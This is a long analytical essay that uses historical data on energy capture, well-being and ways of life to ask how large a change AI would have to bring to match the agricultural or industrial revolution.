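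Worldwide, total energy use clearly grew by a larger factor in the farming era than it has since 1800, while energy use per person grew by about the same factor in both eras. If energy use per person had risen everywhere as much as in Morris's core, total use would have grown about 1,300-fold in the farming era, when population grew 167-fold, and about 50-fold since 1800. Both totals are probably too high, because most people lived outside the core.

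### How far to trust the figures

Morris says his estimates involve "constant guesswork". He is fairly confident about foragers, because their bodies needed about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day and the remains of their camps suggest that they used about the same amount for everything else. He thinks his figure for 1700 is probably within 10 percent of the truth. He has much less evidence for the years in between.

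Experts' estimates of Roman energy capture differ widely. Those based on the economy's output imply only about 4,400 to 7,600 kilocalories per person per day for the whole empire, and at most about 12,700 for Italy. Morris uses 31,000, arguing that the lower figures include little besides food and leave out the wood and other materials that people gathered for themselves. Roman wages imply an average of about 25,000, but they vary so much that nobody puts much confidence in it. If the true figure for Italy was closer to 12,700, Rome was far below the limit for farming societies, and the evidence that they had reached it is weaker.

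Cook gave no sources for his estimates. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, calls this infuriating but reports that his own research kept producing similar numbers. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Morris started from Cook's numbers and relied on Cook's figure for 1400 to estimate the one for 1700.

Wrigley's data provide a better check. They give 72,000 kilocalories per person in the 1850s, close to Cook's 77,000 for western Europe in 1860. The estimates agree less well for earlier dates. Wrigley's 14,000 for the 1560s is about half of Morris's figure for the core, partly because Wrigley leaves out raw materials such as building timber and wool. For 1800, Morris attributes less than a fifth of energy capture to fossil fuels, while in Wrigley's table coal provides almost four fifths of the energy used in England and Wales.

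The comparison between the eras holds even if the estimates are moderately wrong. If the true figure for 1800 was 30,000 instead of 38,000, farming multiplied energy capture sixfold and industry nearly eightfold. No plausible correction would make energy capture grow as fast in the farming era as in the industrial one.

A larger problem is that these figures cover only the Western core, not the whole world. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser could find no long-run global estimates and guessed that a global curve would rise less steeply. Even in Morris's other core, East Asia, energy capture rose less than threefold, from 36,000 kilocalories in the Yangzi delta in 1800 to 104,000 in Japan in 2000, while the Western core's rose sixfold.

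Averages also don't show who controlled the energy. The labour and bricks that went into the temples at Eridu, in what is now Iraq, count toward energy capture per person, though most people there probably had little say over their use.

### Energy used and work done

Energy capture measures the energy that people take in, including what they waste. Suppose one family burns ten logs on an open fire that loses nine tenths of its heat up the chimney, and another burns two logs in a stove that loses half. Both homes get the same heat, but by this measure the first family commands five times as much energy.

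The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has begun to address this problem for the present day. Its 2026 outlook focuses strongly on "useful energy" for the first time, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the website Carbon Brief. *Useful energy demand (IEA)* (van der Leun, 2026) explains that this is the energy that directly provides a service such as movement, heat or cooling. Ordinary energy statistics do not include it, so even modern figures have to be estimates. Nobody is likely to produce a reliable series back to 10,000 BC, because useful energy then depended on how well people built their hearths.

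Energy capture does not reflect gains in efficiency unless people also use more energy, which matters for both revolutions. A better plough lets the same ox do more useful work, and a better steam engine gets more motion from the same coal.

### What AI would have to do to register

AI could match the industrial era by multiplying energy use per person by six. In the United States, that would mean about 1.4 million kilocalories a day, or 67 one-kilowatt heaters per person running constantly. Matching the era's fiftyfold jump in the growth rate is harder to define, because energy use per person in the leading economy seems to have stopped growing by 2000, and multiplying a growth rate of zero leaves it at zero. Cook's figure for the 1970s and Morris's for 2000 are both 230,000 kilocalories a day.

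The world average is lower than the American one, so a sixfold increase would require less energy per person. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* treats 13 exajoules as 3 percent of the world's final energy use, the energy delivered to homes, vehicles and businesses. The total is therefore about 430 exajoules a year, or 34,000 kilocalories per person per day. Counting food, raw materials and the heat that power stations lose would raise this figure, but it would still be far below the American one. AI could achieve much of a sixfold increase in the world average by helping poorer countries use as much energy per person as America already does.

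AI still uses little electricity on this scale. Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 percent. The last two columns below use today's final energy use and population throughout.

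| Data centres | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Share of world electricity | Compared with today's final energy use | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 140 |
| 2030, IEA projection | 950 | about 3% | 0.8% | 270 |
| 2035, BloombergNEF projection | 2,354 | 7% | 2% | 670 |

Data centres' electricity use in 2025 was about the energy in a large banana per person per day. Even the use projected for 2035 in BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) would be very small compared with the increase in energy use during the industrial revolution. Solar output is forecast to grow by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, more than all data centres used in 2025.

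Data centres would have to use about 1,240 times as much energy as they do now to increase world energy use sixfold. Their electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, and at that rate they would take 45 years to reach that level.

AI could have a larger effect by making the rest of the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. It expects the increase to be small because most of the growth would be in rich countries' knowledge-intensive services, which need relatively little energy. It also estimates that existing uses of AI could save about 3 percent of final energy use if people adopted them widely, which could cancel most of the increase.

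These estimates apply to AI that makes existing work more productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI and robots could also build more robots, factories and power stations, in which case the result would be very different. Such an economy would need steel, chips and electricity in proportion to its size, at least until its machines became more efficient. If output and energy use both grew by 30 percent a year, energy use would rise sixfold in about seven years. If energy use grew half as fast as output, the same rise would take about thirteen years.

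An expansion that fast would require overcoming physical bottlenecks much sooner than the energy industry does now. The IEA already reports shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips, even though data centres use only a small share of the world's energy. Sunlight would not be the limit for a long time. An ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, at least forty times the share that plants capture, so the old limit on farming societies' energy would not apply.

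### Great change with little extra energy

A society can change a great deal without using more energy per person. In Morris's figures, energy capture in the Western core rose by only about a third between 1000 BC and 1300. Over roughly the same period, the population of the world's largest states grew thirtyfold. Between Cook's estimate and 2000, Americans acquired personal computers and the internet. Their income per person grew by about 2 percent a year, enough to raise it 1.8-fold in thirty years, but their energy use per person apparently didn't rise.

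AI may well change society in the same way, because its efficiency is improving quickly. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Using AI for every ordinary internet search would have taken less than 1 percent of data centres' electricity. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the electricity that data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

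Efficiency gains may not keep total energy use down, because people have also started using AI for more demanding tasks. Making videos, reasoning through problems and carrying out long tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. People have often used more of an energy service when it became cheaper, and the same could happen with AI.

AI's effect on energy use depends largely on how much power each AI worker needs. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If AI workers used the same, the 61 billion needed to match the industrial revolution's effect on population would raise the world's current final energy use by less than half, far less than the sixfold increase of the industrial era. If each needed a kilowatt, even for the same work, they would add more than four times the world's current use, and AI would come close to matching the industrial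 revolution on this measure too.

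## Well-being: whether people lived better

A family that uses six times as much energy as its great-grandparents did probably lives better than they did, but energy use doesn't measure how well people live. Morris calls modern Japan more developed than medieval Japan, but adds that this implies nothing about whether the Japanese are happier now. To find out whether people lived better, we need to know how long they lived, how healthy they were, how hard they worked and how much they had.

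### Muehlhauser's six measures

In 2017, Muehlhauser tried to work out whether people's lives had improved over the last three thousand years. He began by listing what he thinks matters most in a life: happiness, health, material comfort, good relationships, and the power to live as one wants. He divided this power into energy, technology, and political freedom.

He then looked for figures going back to 1000 BC but found none for happiness or relationships, which researchers have measured only recently. He chose six measures for the rest.

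| Measure | Why he chose it | Basis of the figures before 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Reflects hunger, disease, violence and accidents together | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years |
| Income per head | Shows what people can buy | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Extra money helps the poorest most | A line showing nearly everyone as poor (estimates begin in 1820) |
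| Energy capture | More energy makes almost any goal easier | Morris's estimates for the Western and Eastern cores |
| War-making capacity | Stands in for technology in general | Morris's scores for the same cores |
| Share of people living in democracies | Democracies respond more to their citizens and protect more of their rights | Zero, because the dataset begins in 1800 |

War-making capacity is the oddest choice of measure. Muehlhauser reasons that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and cargo, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably mass-produce fertiliser and penicillin. Wars have also left unusually good records. Morris gives the West 250 points for military power in 2000 and less than 0.2 to any army before 1600. But the modern score includes nuclear weapons, so this measure counts a bigger arsenal as an improvement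 in human life.

### The bend after 1800

Compared with what came later, all six curves are nearly flat for almost three thousand years, then turn sharply upward between about 1800 and 1880. Average life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industry, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Income per head stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

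Income rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000 in these figures, which include DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods. Without that allowance, the rise was about eightfold, still far more than the roughly twofold variation of the previous three thousand years.

The flatness of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser drew the early parts of the life expectancy and poverty lines himself, to match what historians generally believe, and he set democracy at zero for lack of data. The measures also overlap, since a country can hardly escape extreme poverty without its income rising. Still, the lines he drew are probably not far wrong. Every regional estimate he found of ancient or medieval life expectancy was below 45 years, and many were much lower.

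These curves are the evidence for Muehlhauser's view that nothing else in recorded history compares with the industrial revolution. By his estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, yet life expectancy soon returned to roughly its old level. He doubts that a disaster such as the fall of Rome prevented an earlier industrial revolution, which would have made the disaster more important than the charts show. The ancient Greeks had a simple steam engine and a geared calculating device, but an industrial revolution seems to have needed several conditions at once, and he sees little sign that they were all in place.

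He is much less sure that industry caused the improvement. He assumes it did for convenience, but calls the assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. If something else lengthened lives or spread democracy, the bend in the curves overstates the industrial revolution's effect, and AI could match that effect with a smaller improvement.

### What AI would have to add

Muehlhauser notes that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a twelfth of the worldwide gain since industrialisation. He expects AI that could do most human work to matter far more than such a cure, though he has no precise estimate.

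Some of the industrial era's gains cannot be repeated. Extreme poverty can't fall below zero, and the share of people living in democracies can't exceed 100 percent. Life expectancy was about 66 in 2000, so a second gain of 36 years would bring it to about 102, which would probably require medicine that slows ageing itself. Income has no obvious ceiling, and repeating its rise would bring the average to about $214,000 a year with the allowance for new goods, or about $53,000 without it.

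### Happiness and slavery

The most serious gap in Muehlhauser's charts is the lack of data on happiness, and he finds it hard to say whether a happiness curve would bend as the others do. People today who live about as poorly as most people did before 1800 score far below average in surveys of well-being, which suggests that the curve would bend. But people get used to their circumstances, so our ancestors may have been more content than their poverty suggests.

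He would also have preferred to measure political freedom by the share of people who were not enslaved. He started a spreadsheet of regional estimates but never finished it, and he changed his mind several times about when the curve would bend. In France, serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery by about 1200, centuries before industrialization. But serfs were hardly free, and slavery still flourished elsewhere. The worldwide movement to abolish slavery more or less began with British campaigners between about 1800 and 1840, which would fit the other curves well.

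### Who gained, and when

The bend on a world chart does not show how the first industrial workers fared, which historians have long argued over. Pessimists think the early decades of industry brought British workers crowded towns, harsh discipline and little extra pay, while optimists think living standards were already rising. Muehlhauser writes that even in Britain, industrialisation probably took several decades to improve life for most people.

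Height is one measure of well-being, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. The economic historian Gregory Clark collected height figures from many countries in *A Farewell to Alms* (2006). English convicts born between 1710 and 1759 averaged 171 cm, while a sample of convicts from 1770 to 1815 averaged only 166 cm. This fall supports the pessimists, but the comparison is rough, because English soldiers in the 1830s averaged 169 cm and the courts may have convicted different sorts of people in different decades. Factories also can't have been the only cause of poor growth, because Malthus observed in 1798 that labourers' sons in the countryside were often stunted.

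Clark also argues that on the eve of the industrial revolution, the typical Englishman already worked at least 10 hours a day on 300 or more days a year. If so, factories did not force contented peasants into endless labour, though they did not immediately reduce the work either.

Clark argues that unskilled workers gained more from industrialisation in the long run than landowners or owners of capital did. His claim covers two centuries, so it is compatible with the pessimists' account of the first few decades. An observer in Britain in 1830 could have seen mills and steam engines but little improvement in most people's lives. An AI transition could look equally disappointing for a generation and still turn out to be large.

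The gains also reached some countries much later than others, or only in part. When Clark wrote, he thought people in Malawi and Tanzania consumed less than the average person in a pre-industrial society. Muehlhauser quotes a finding that no country now has a lower life expectancy than the best-performing countries had in 1800. If both are right, people in the poorest countries live longer than their ancestors without consuming more, and whether industry has improved their lives depends on whether we measure life expectancy or consumption.

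### The skeletons of the first farmers

Muehlhauser says the agricultural revolution is perhaps the best candidate for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, but his charts start too late to include it. Researchers who study the bones of the first farmers usually find that these farmers grew less than foragers.

A review described in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. The decline seems to have been especially large in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates it at about 9 cm for men. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described impaired growth after farming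 arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports an emerging consensus that both diet and disease were responsible. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods and ran a greater risk of famine, and people in permanent settlements caught more infections.

In some regions, however, height stayed the same or rose. Clark's figures for Europe show almost no change, from 168 cm among the last foragers to 167 cm among early farmers.

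Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, estimated the heights of 361 people who lived in and around Italy over the last 30,000 years, and placed them on a continuous timeline instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers. Average height fell slowly after the ice age, then faster from about 9,000 years ago. Farming arrived in the region about 8,100 years ago, and average height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. A researcher who compared only the average forager with the average farmer would have attributed the whole decline to farming, even though it began earlier.

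Parkinson and colleagues also analysed chemical traces of diet in the bones of 1,986 people and found no significant change when farming arrived. This method distinguishes broad types of food, such as fish from land animals, so it could easily miss a shortage of vitamins. The researchers suggest that early farmers may have grown less because their bodies used more energy to fight infection and bear children. If so, they were shorter partly because of the higher birth rates that followed farming.

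Farming societies may eventually have kept more of their children alive, but there is little sign that the first farmers lived longer than foragers. According to a summary that Muehlhauser quotes, about half of all forager children died before the age of five, compared with a quarter to a third in countries such as England and Sweden in the 1500s. The same summary puts life expectancy in northern Egypt between 6000 and 3000 BC at 21 years.

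### Food for an hour's work

Farmers' poor health does not prove that farming was a worse way to get food. As the economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011), they could have been ill because they lived close to one another and to their animals, even if they produced more food per hour than foragers.

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles (2011) estimated how much food an hour of work produced. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers with only hand tools, along with some archaeological evidence. He counted the time spent husking and grinding grain, which sometimes took half of all farm work, and subtracted grain lost in storage or kept for seed. Because the first farmers had plenty of land, he raised the farming figures by 8 percent.

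Farming produced 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging produced 1,662. At those rates, a family of five needing 2,000 kilocalories per person each day would have to work a total of 9.6 hours a day if they farmed and 6 hours if they foraged.

Bowles then allowed for risk and delay. A farmer who depends on two crops suffers more from a bad year than a forager who eats many wild species, and the farmer also has to wait months for the harvest. With these adjustments, an hour of farming was worth a little less than three fifths of an hour of foraging.

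Most of the known biases make farming look more productive, so the true gap may have been wider. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. But the foraging figures vary widely and come from few societies. The gap also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in one of Bowles's two tests. He concludes only that the evidence does not support the idea that the first farmers were more productive.

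It is puzzling that anyone took up farming if it yielded so little food per hour. Bowles's answer starts from the difference between a forager's average hour and the last hour of the day. Suppose a forager gets 2,500 kilocalories in the first hour, from the best foods nearby, but only 600 in the last, from digging up poor roots. Farming for that last hour instead would yield 1,041 kilocalories, a gain of 441. This explains why many foragers farmed a little, but not why anyone farmed full-time, since that meant giving up the best wild foods too.

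Bowles explains full-time farming by its effects on whole groups. A few groups probably lived where farming happened to be productive. Settled mothers could raise more children, and farmers with food stores and livestock to protect had reason to arm themselves. Their descendants could then push foragers off the land. Farming could therefore have spread across the world without making farmers better off.

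### Foragers and the English of 1800

Clark extends the argument to the whole farming era. He claims that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC, and that most people in Asia were probably worse off. He attributes this to the Malthusian economy.

He supports the claim with three kinds of evidence:

- Life expectancy at birth was 30 to 35 years both for early foragers and for the world of 1800.
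- Men averaged about 164 cm worldwide around 1800. The median for recent foragers and other small-scale societies is 165 cm, and skeletons from before the time of Christ average 168 cm.
- Men in 13 societies that still hunt or forage work a median of 5.9 hours a day, including cooking and child care. English workers in 1800 did 8 to 9 hours of paid work a day, averaged over the whole year.

The working hours are weaker evidence about foraging than they seem, because ten of the 13 societies also grow crops. They suggest that long hours came with later, more intensive farming rather than with the earliest farming. A short working day also doesn't always mean an easy life. Hiwi men in Venezuela foraged for less than two hours a day, but the Hiwi ate only about 1,700 kilocalories each a day and often complained of hunger.

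Maddison estimated that income per head in western Europe rose from $450 in AD 1 to $1,232 in 1820, rather than standing still. Clark rejects such figures in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of the same book, and argues that living standards in farming societies were, if anything, lower than those of our remote ancestors.

Morris calls Clark's claim mistaken. He agrees that larger populations consumed the extra food, but argues that they did not use up the houses and pots that raised energy capture. Malthus himself had noticed that food limits population while manufactured goods do not.

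Clark and Morris disagree partly because they look at different evidence. Clark's definition of income includes clothing, heat, light, housing and furniture, so Morris's evidence counts against Clark under that definition. But height and life expectancy depend mostly on food and disease, so better housing would hardly affect them.

Better housing and other goods besides food may have raised living standards only modestly. Clark suggests that people before 1800 may have spent about 80 percent of their income on food. If so, tripling everything else they consumed would have raised their total consumption by only 40 percent. A 40 percent gain over ten thousand years is tiny compared with the gains after 1800, and longer hours of work may have cancelled it.

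### When the change is for the worse

Farming may have made people worse off. The first farmers were often shorter and sicker than foragers and probably worked harder for their food, at least in some regions. Their descendants gained better houses and more possessions, but not clearly longer or healthier lives until after 1800. Industrialization may not have helped at first, but it later greatly improved most of what Muehlhauser could measure.

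If farming made life worse and still belongs in the definition of transformative AI, then a transition can count as transformative without improving life. Karnofsky's wording is consistent with this, and two of his examples, surveillance technology and autonomous weapons, could easily do harm.

Muehlhauser allows for harmful transformations, such as a "reverse industrial revolution" that would return human well-being to its pre-industrial level, or lower, within a century or two. Human extinction would be the extreme case, since it would reduce every measure to zero.

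He found no example of such a reversal in recorded history, so he had to guess how large a disaster would cause one. The First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed about 4.1 percent of the world's population without stopping the upward trend. He multiplied that by four and rounded the result down to 15 percent, or about 1.2 billion people today. He admits the choice is somewhat arbitrary and adds that a worldwide authoritarian government could do comparable damage while killing far fewer people.

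Anyone who defines transformative AI by its effect on well-being has to count large losses as well as large gains. An AI catastrophe of this kind would therefore be transformative, and so would AI that put everyone under permanent surveillance.

The size of the change is a harder problem than its direction. AI only has to match the revolution with the smaller effect. For average well-being, that is almost certainly the agricultural revolution, which may have changed people's height by a few centimetres and added some hours of work. Many ordinary technologies have changed people's lives by more than that. Well-being is a demanding standard only if AI has to match the industrial revolution.

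Farming's effect on well-being looks much larger if we add up well-being across everyone alive instead of averaging it. Population grew about 167-fold between the start of farming and 1800, so if most lives were worth living, total well-being could have fallen only if the average fell by more than 99 percent. By this measure, the growth in population far outweighs the farmers' smaller bodies and longer working days.

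## Way of life: how differently people lived

A farm labourer's daughter who went to work in a cotton mill lived very differently from her mother, though she was not necessarily happier or healthier. She worked indoors by the clock, bought her bread, and lived on a street with people her grandparents had never met. Measured by way of life, a transition is large if it changes much of what most people ordinarily do, whether it leaves them better or worse off.

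That is too vague to test as it stands, but it breaks down into parts that historians can check:

- how most people get their living;
- where they settle;
- how households work and how many children they raise;
- who owns things, and how unequal people are;
- who rules;
- what people value.

The size of the change in each part of a way of life depends on how many people it reaches. A village of fifty families still gets its living much as before if one family opens a shop and the rest go on farming, but not if forty-five families open shops.

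### Childe's Neolithic Revolution

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, who popularised the term "Neolithic Revolution", argued in *Man Makes Himself* (1936) that some prehistoric changes were comparable to the industrial revolution and that historians should judge both by the same standard. He thought it pointless to ask whether either had been progress, because the answer depends on whom you ask. A pickpocket, for example, would regret the arrival of electric light. He proposed looking for an upward bend in the population curve instead.

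Childe's evidence for such a bend in Britain is weaker than it looks. He gives a population of 6.5 million in 1750 and 16.3 million in 1801, but the first figure seems to cover only England and Wales, and the second the United Kingdom, including Ireland. England and Wales alone had about 9 million people in 1801, so their population had grown by less than 40 percent, not the 150 percent his figures imply. He had no population figures for the start of farming, and later radiocarbon evidence is mixed.

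Childe's account of what changed has lasted better. In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), he defined a revolution as the culmination of a gradual change in a society's economy and organisation that causes or accompanies a dramatic rise in population. By this definition, the revolution is the change in how people live, and the population curve only helps archaeologists detect it.

Childe explained how farming would reorganise life. A crop has to last until the next harvest, and farmers have to save part of it for seed, so they need to plan ahead and build stores. The most substantial structures that survive from the early farming villages of the Fayum, in Egypt, are grain pits lined with basketwork. Hunters' children are a burden for years, but even small children can help on a farm by pulling weeds and scaring birds off the crop.

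Nearly everyone in a Neolithic village still produced food, and households made their own tools. A typical village had 200 to 400 people. Childe placed kings, priests and full-time craftsmen in a separate "Urban Revolution", which began about 5,000 years ago. By then, irrigated fields beside the Nile, Tigris, Euphrates and Indus produced enough to feed people who grew no food. The cities of Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, had 7,000 to 20,000 inhabitants. Peasants handed over their small surplus to a temple or a king, and the priests and officials who controlled it became a ruling class.

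Childe also warned against equating farming with settled life. Many early farmers moved on whenever they exhausted the soil, while some fishing peoples on Canada's Pacific coast built villages of large wooden houses.

### What changed in each part

| Part | Most foragers | Most farming societies | Industrial societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a living | Hunting, fishing and gathering | Growing food | Wages, mostly from other work |
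| Settlement | Camps that move with the seasons | Villages, and later some cities | Towns and cities |
| Household | Fewer births than farmers | More births, and children who work | Few births, and children at school |
| Property and rank | Few possessions, little lasting rank | Inherited land, and often slavery or serfdom | Great differences in wealth, few legal ranks |
| Rule | No permanent rulers | At first none, later mostly kings | Large states, many of them elected |
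| Values | Equality | Obedience to superiors | Equality, at least in principle |

The table simplifies a great deal. *The Neolithic Revolution and Human Societies* describes forager societies as diverse, some simple and others complex. The table also leaves out herders, who lived off their animals and often conquered farmers.

Farming changed how people produced food, but nearly everyone still worked at producing it. Childe thought that even in the first cities most citizens were probably still peasants. Industrialization moved most workers into other jobs. By 1851 only about a fifth of workers in England and Wales were in farming, and slightly more than half of the population lived in towns. Today about 1% of British workers are in farming.

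Farming seems to have added about two births per woman, while women in industrial societies eventually had fewer children than foragers did. Industrialization also moved work out of the home. A Neolithic household made most of what it used, whereas a mill worker's family bought most things with its wages. In time, mill workers' children went to school instead of to work.

### Morris on energy and values

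On an archaeological dig in Greece in 1982, Ian Morris saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked the man why she wasn't riding, and he answered that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris builds a theory of moral values around this exchange. He thinks the old man had largely the values of a farming society, while Morris and the other students had those of a society that runs on fossil fuels.

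Morris argues that the way people capture energy determines which forms of society succeed, and that each form rewards certain values. Foragers tend to value equality and are fairly tolerant of violence. According to a review quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he thinks at least a tenth of them died violently as adults. Farmers tend to value hierarchy and are less tolerant of violence. People in fossil-fuel societies mostly value equality, as foragers do, and tolerate violence least.

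He sets out the reasons in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), a podcast interview. Foragers have to keep moving, which limits what they can do and how much energy they can capture. Farming societies needed roads, ports and irrigation, and top-down organisation proved the most successful way to provide them. Rich landowners also needed labourers, but harvests were too small to pay wages that would attract free people, so the landowners used force. In time, people came to see this as right. Rulers suppressed violence among their subjects because a farmer who burns down his neighbour's farm reduces the taxes that both can pay.

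In nineteenth-century Britain, many people outside the old elite were growing rich from industry. Morris thinks that giving more of them the vote helped the country use its new energy, and that other countries copied what worked. In his view, people make their own choices, and their energy source changes the drawbacks of each choice but doesn't determine what their society is like.

The theory covers only attitudes to hierarchy and violence. Morris expects other values to follow the same pattern and says that critics could refute him by showing that they don't.

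The book includes replies from four critics. According to a review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017), the classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris treats competition and efficiency, the ideals of modern capitalism, as if they drove all of history, and argued that classical Athens was too important an exception to set aside. The historian Jonathan Spence complained that the theory gives no sense of what life was like in any of these societies. Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies, and that the issue is how much simplification a problem requires. He rejected the charge about ideology and credited people's common sense, meaning their ability to learn from experience.

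Pitetti also objects to how Morris assigns societies to ages. Morris describes a research trip to Kenya on which he gave up his egalitarian principles and hired local women to cook and fetch water, and he presents this as adapting to a farming society. Pitetti answers that Kenya supplies and depends on the same fossil-fuel economy as England. If so, modern values include accepting a good deal of inequality when it is far away.

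Trading cities such as Athens and Venice are the hardest cases for Morris's theory. He explains their unusually modern values by the extra energy they gained from trade. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, replies that nobody has shown how importing goods such as spices leads people to believe in equality. He argues that merchants need individual initiative, social mobility and reliable law, which explains those values without reference to energy. He also doubts that farming required slavery. If an extra labourer added little to the harvest, a landowner had reason to employ fewer people rather than enslave more.

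Ranalli's explanation seems to fit the trading cities better, and it still links values to how people make a living. But under this explanation the organisation of work matters more than the amount of energy people use, so a new technology could change what people value without raising energy use.

### Farming without kings

In *How to change the course of human history*, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the pattern that Morris is trying to explain. They deny that foragers were generally equal or that farming led straight to hierarchy.

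Some forager societies were markedly unequal. At Sungir, in Russia, Ice Age hunters buried a man with nearly 3,000 carved ivory beads, and two children with similar riches. Hunter-gatherers also seem to have built the large carved stone enclosures at Göbekli Tepe, in Turkey, about 11,000 years ago. Graeber and Wengrow suspect that many such societies changed their organisation with the seasons. On the northwest coast of Canada, hereditary nobles held court over commoners and slaves in winter, but the courts broke up for the summer fishing. In the nineteenth century, the Cheyenne and Lakota of the American Great Plains appointed a police force that could whip or imprison people, but only during the buffalo hunt and the rituals that followed.

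Some farming societies had little visible hierarchy. Cities in Mesopotamia and the Indus Valley flourished for more than 500 years without leaving any trace of royal tombs or standing armies. Around AD 200 the 120,000 people of Teotihuacan, in Mexico, stopped building pyramids and rebuilt their city as comfortable villas of almost equal size. Graeber and Wengrow write that in most places great concentrations of wealth appeared only thousands of years after farming did. They conclude that the phrase "agricultural revolution" no longer makes sense.

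These cases show that farming did not make hierarchy inevitable, but hierarchy could still have been much more common among farmers. The evidence for equality in the early cities is partly the absence of palaces and tombs, which is weaker than direct evidence of how people made decisions. By 1800, most of the world's farmers lived under kings, emperors or landlords.

In *Four Domestications*, the political scientist James Scott (2011) distinguishes the start of farming from the rise of states, pointing out that people had domesticated grain at least 4,000 years before the first states that lived off it. In Southeast Asia the gap may have been as long as 8,000 years. He thinks states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. Wheat grows above ground and ripens all at once, so a tax collector can see how much there is, cart it away and store it. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground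 for two years after it ripens. A collector has to dig it up root by root, and the load is heavy, worth little and soon spoils.

In Scott's account, early states worked hard to keep people growing grain in one place, and people often gave up farming when they could. Many Native American groups went back to hunting and gathering after European diseases killed so many people that land was no longer scarce.

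Eurozine's *The use and uselessness of agricultural revolutions* finds Scott's later book, *Against the Grain*, compelling in outline but slightly circular, because it looks for the origin of states in places where both states and grain are known to have existed. The book does not consider early societies in Mexico and Central America, even though maize is about as easy to count and tax as wheat. The essay also objects that Scott too often generalizes from Mesopotamia to all of humanity.

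### Package or hindsight

The older view was that these changes came together. Kabo (1985) gives a careful version of it in *The Origins of the Food-Producing Economy*, arguing that social classes, private property and the state could not have developed fully without food production, though the process took thousands of years. Scott also thinks that states needed farming. He and Kabo differ mainly in how much of what came later they credit to farming itself.

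The social changes associated with farming did not all arrive together. *James Scott on the earliest states* (2018) quotes Scott as writing that settled life began long before people domesticated plants and animals. Some foragers had nobles and slaves, while some farmers had neither. States appeared thousands of years after farming began, and only in some places. Farming made large populations, stored wealth and taxation possible, and many societies eventually had all three.

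Hindsight may also have shaped the list of parts. Eurozine traces the standard story to European thinkers who ranked living peoples and put their own kind of farming near the top. Early settlers in Australia recorded Aboriginal people planting crops and managing water. But because these practices did not look like European farming, Europeans maintained for two centuries that Aboriginal Australians had no agriculture.

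The changes that came with industry were more closely linked than those that came with farming. In Britain, wage work, town life, smaller families and voting rights for all adults spread between about 1750 and 1928. The first three have since accompanied industry almost everywhere, but the Soviet Union and China both industrialised without free elections.

On this measure, the size of the agricultural revolution depends heavily on when it ended. If it ended with the first farming villages, it changed how people got their food and probably how many children they had, but most people still had no kings, cities or masters. If it lasted until 1800, it changed all six parts. Someone living in a farming village in 7000 BC could not have known that palaces and tax collectors would follow, and people judging AI after its first few decades may be just as unable to foresee its later effects.

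### If most paid work ended

Foragers, farmers and factory workers lived very differently, but in all three kinds of society most healthy adults had to work, and everyone else depended on them. If AI did most paid work, that would no longer be true. People would have to live on what they owned, on payments from the government or on the generosity of relatives. By the first part of the checklist, this would be a more fundamental change than either revolution.

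Changes in the other parts would be less certain:

- **Settlement.** Many people live in cities to be near jobs. Some would leave if they no longer needed one, but others would stay for friends, hospitals and entertainment.
- **Household.** Schools would lose one of their main purposes, which is to prepare children for work. Parents would have more time, but birth rates have fallen in such different societies that nobody can say whether people would have more children.
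- **Property and rank.** Income would depend on who owned the machines and how much of the proceeds governments shared out. A society could end up with a few enormously rich owners, or with something close to equal incomes.
- **Rule.** Early kings needed peasants' grain, and modern governments need workers' taxes. A government that could live off a handful of AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This is not inevitable, since Norway has remained a democracy despite its large income from oil.
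- **Values.** Praise for hard work might sound as strange as praise for obeying one's lord does now.

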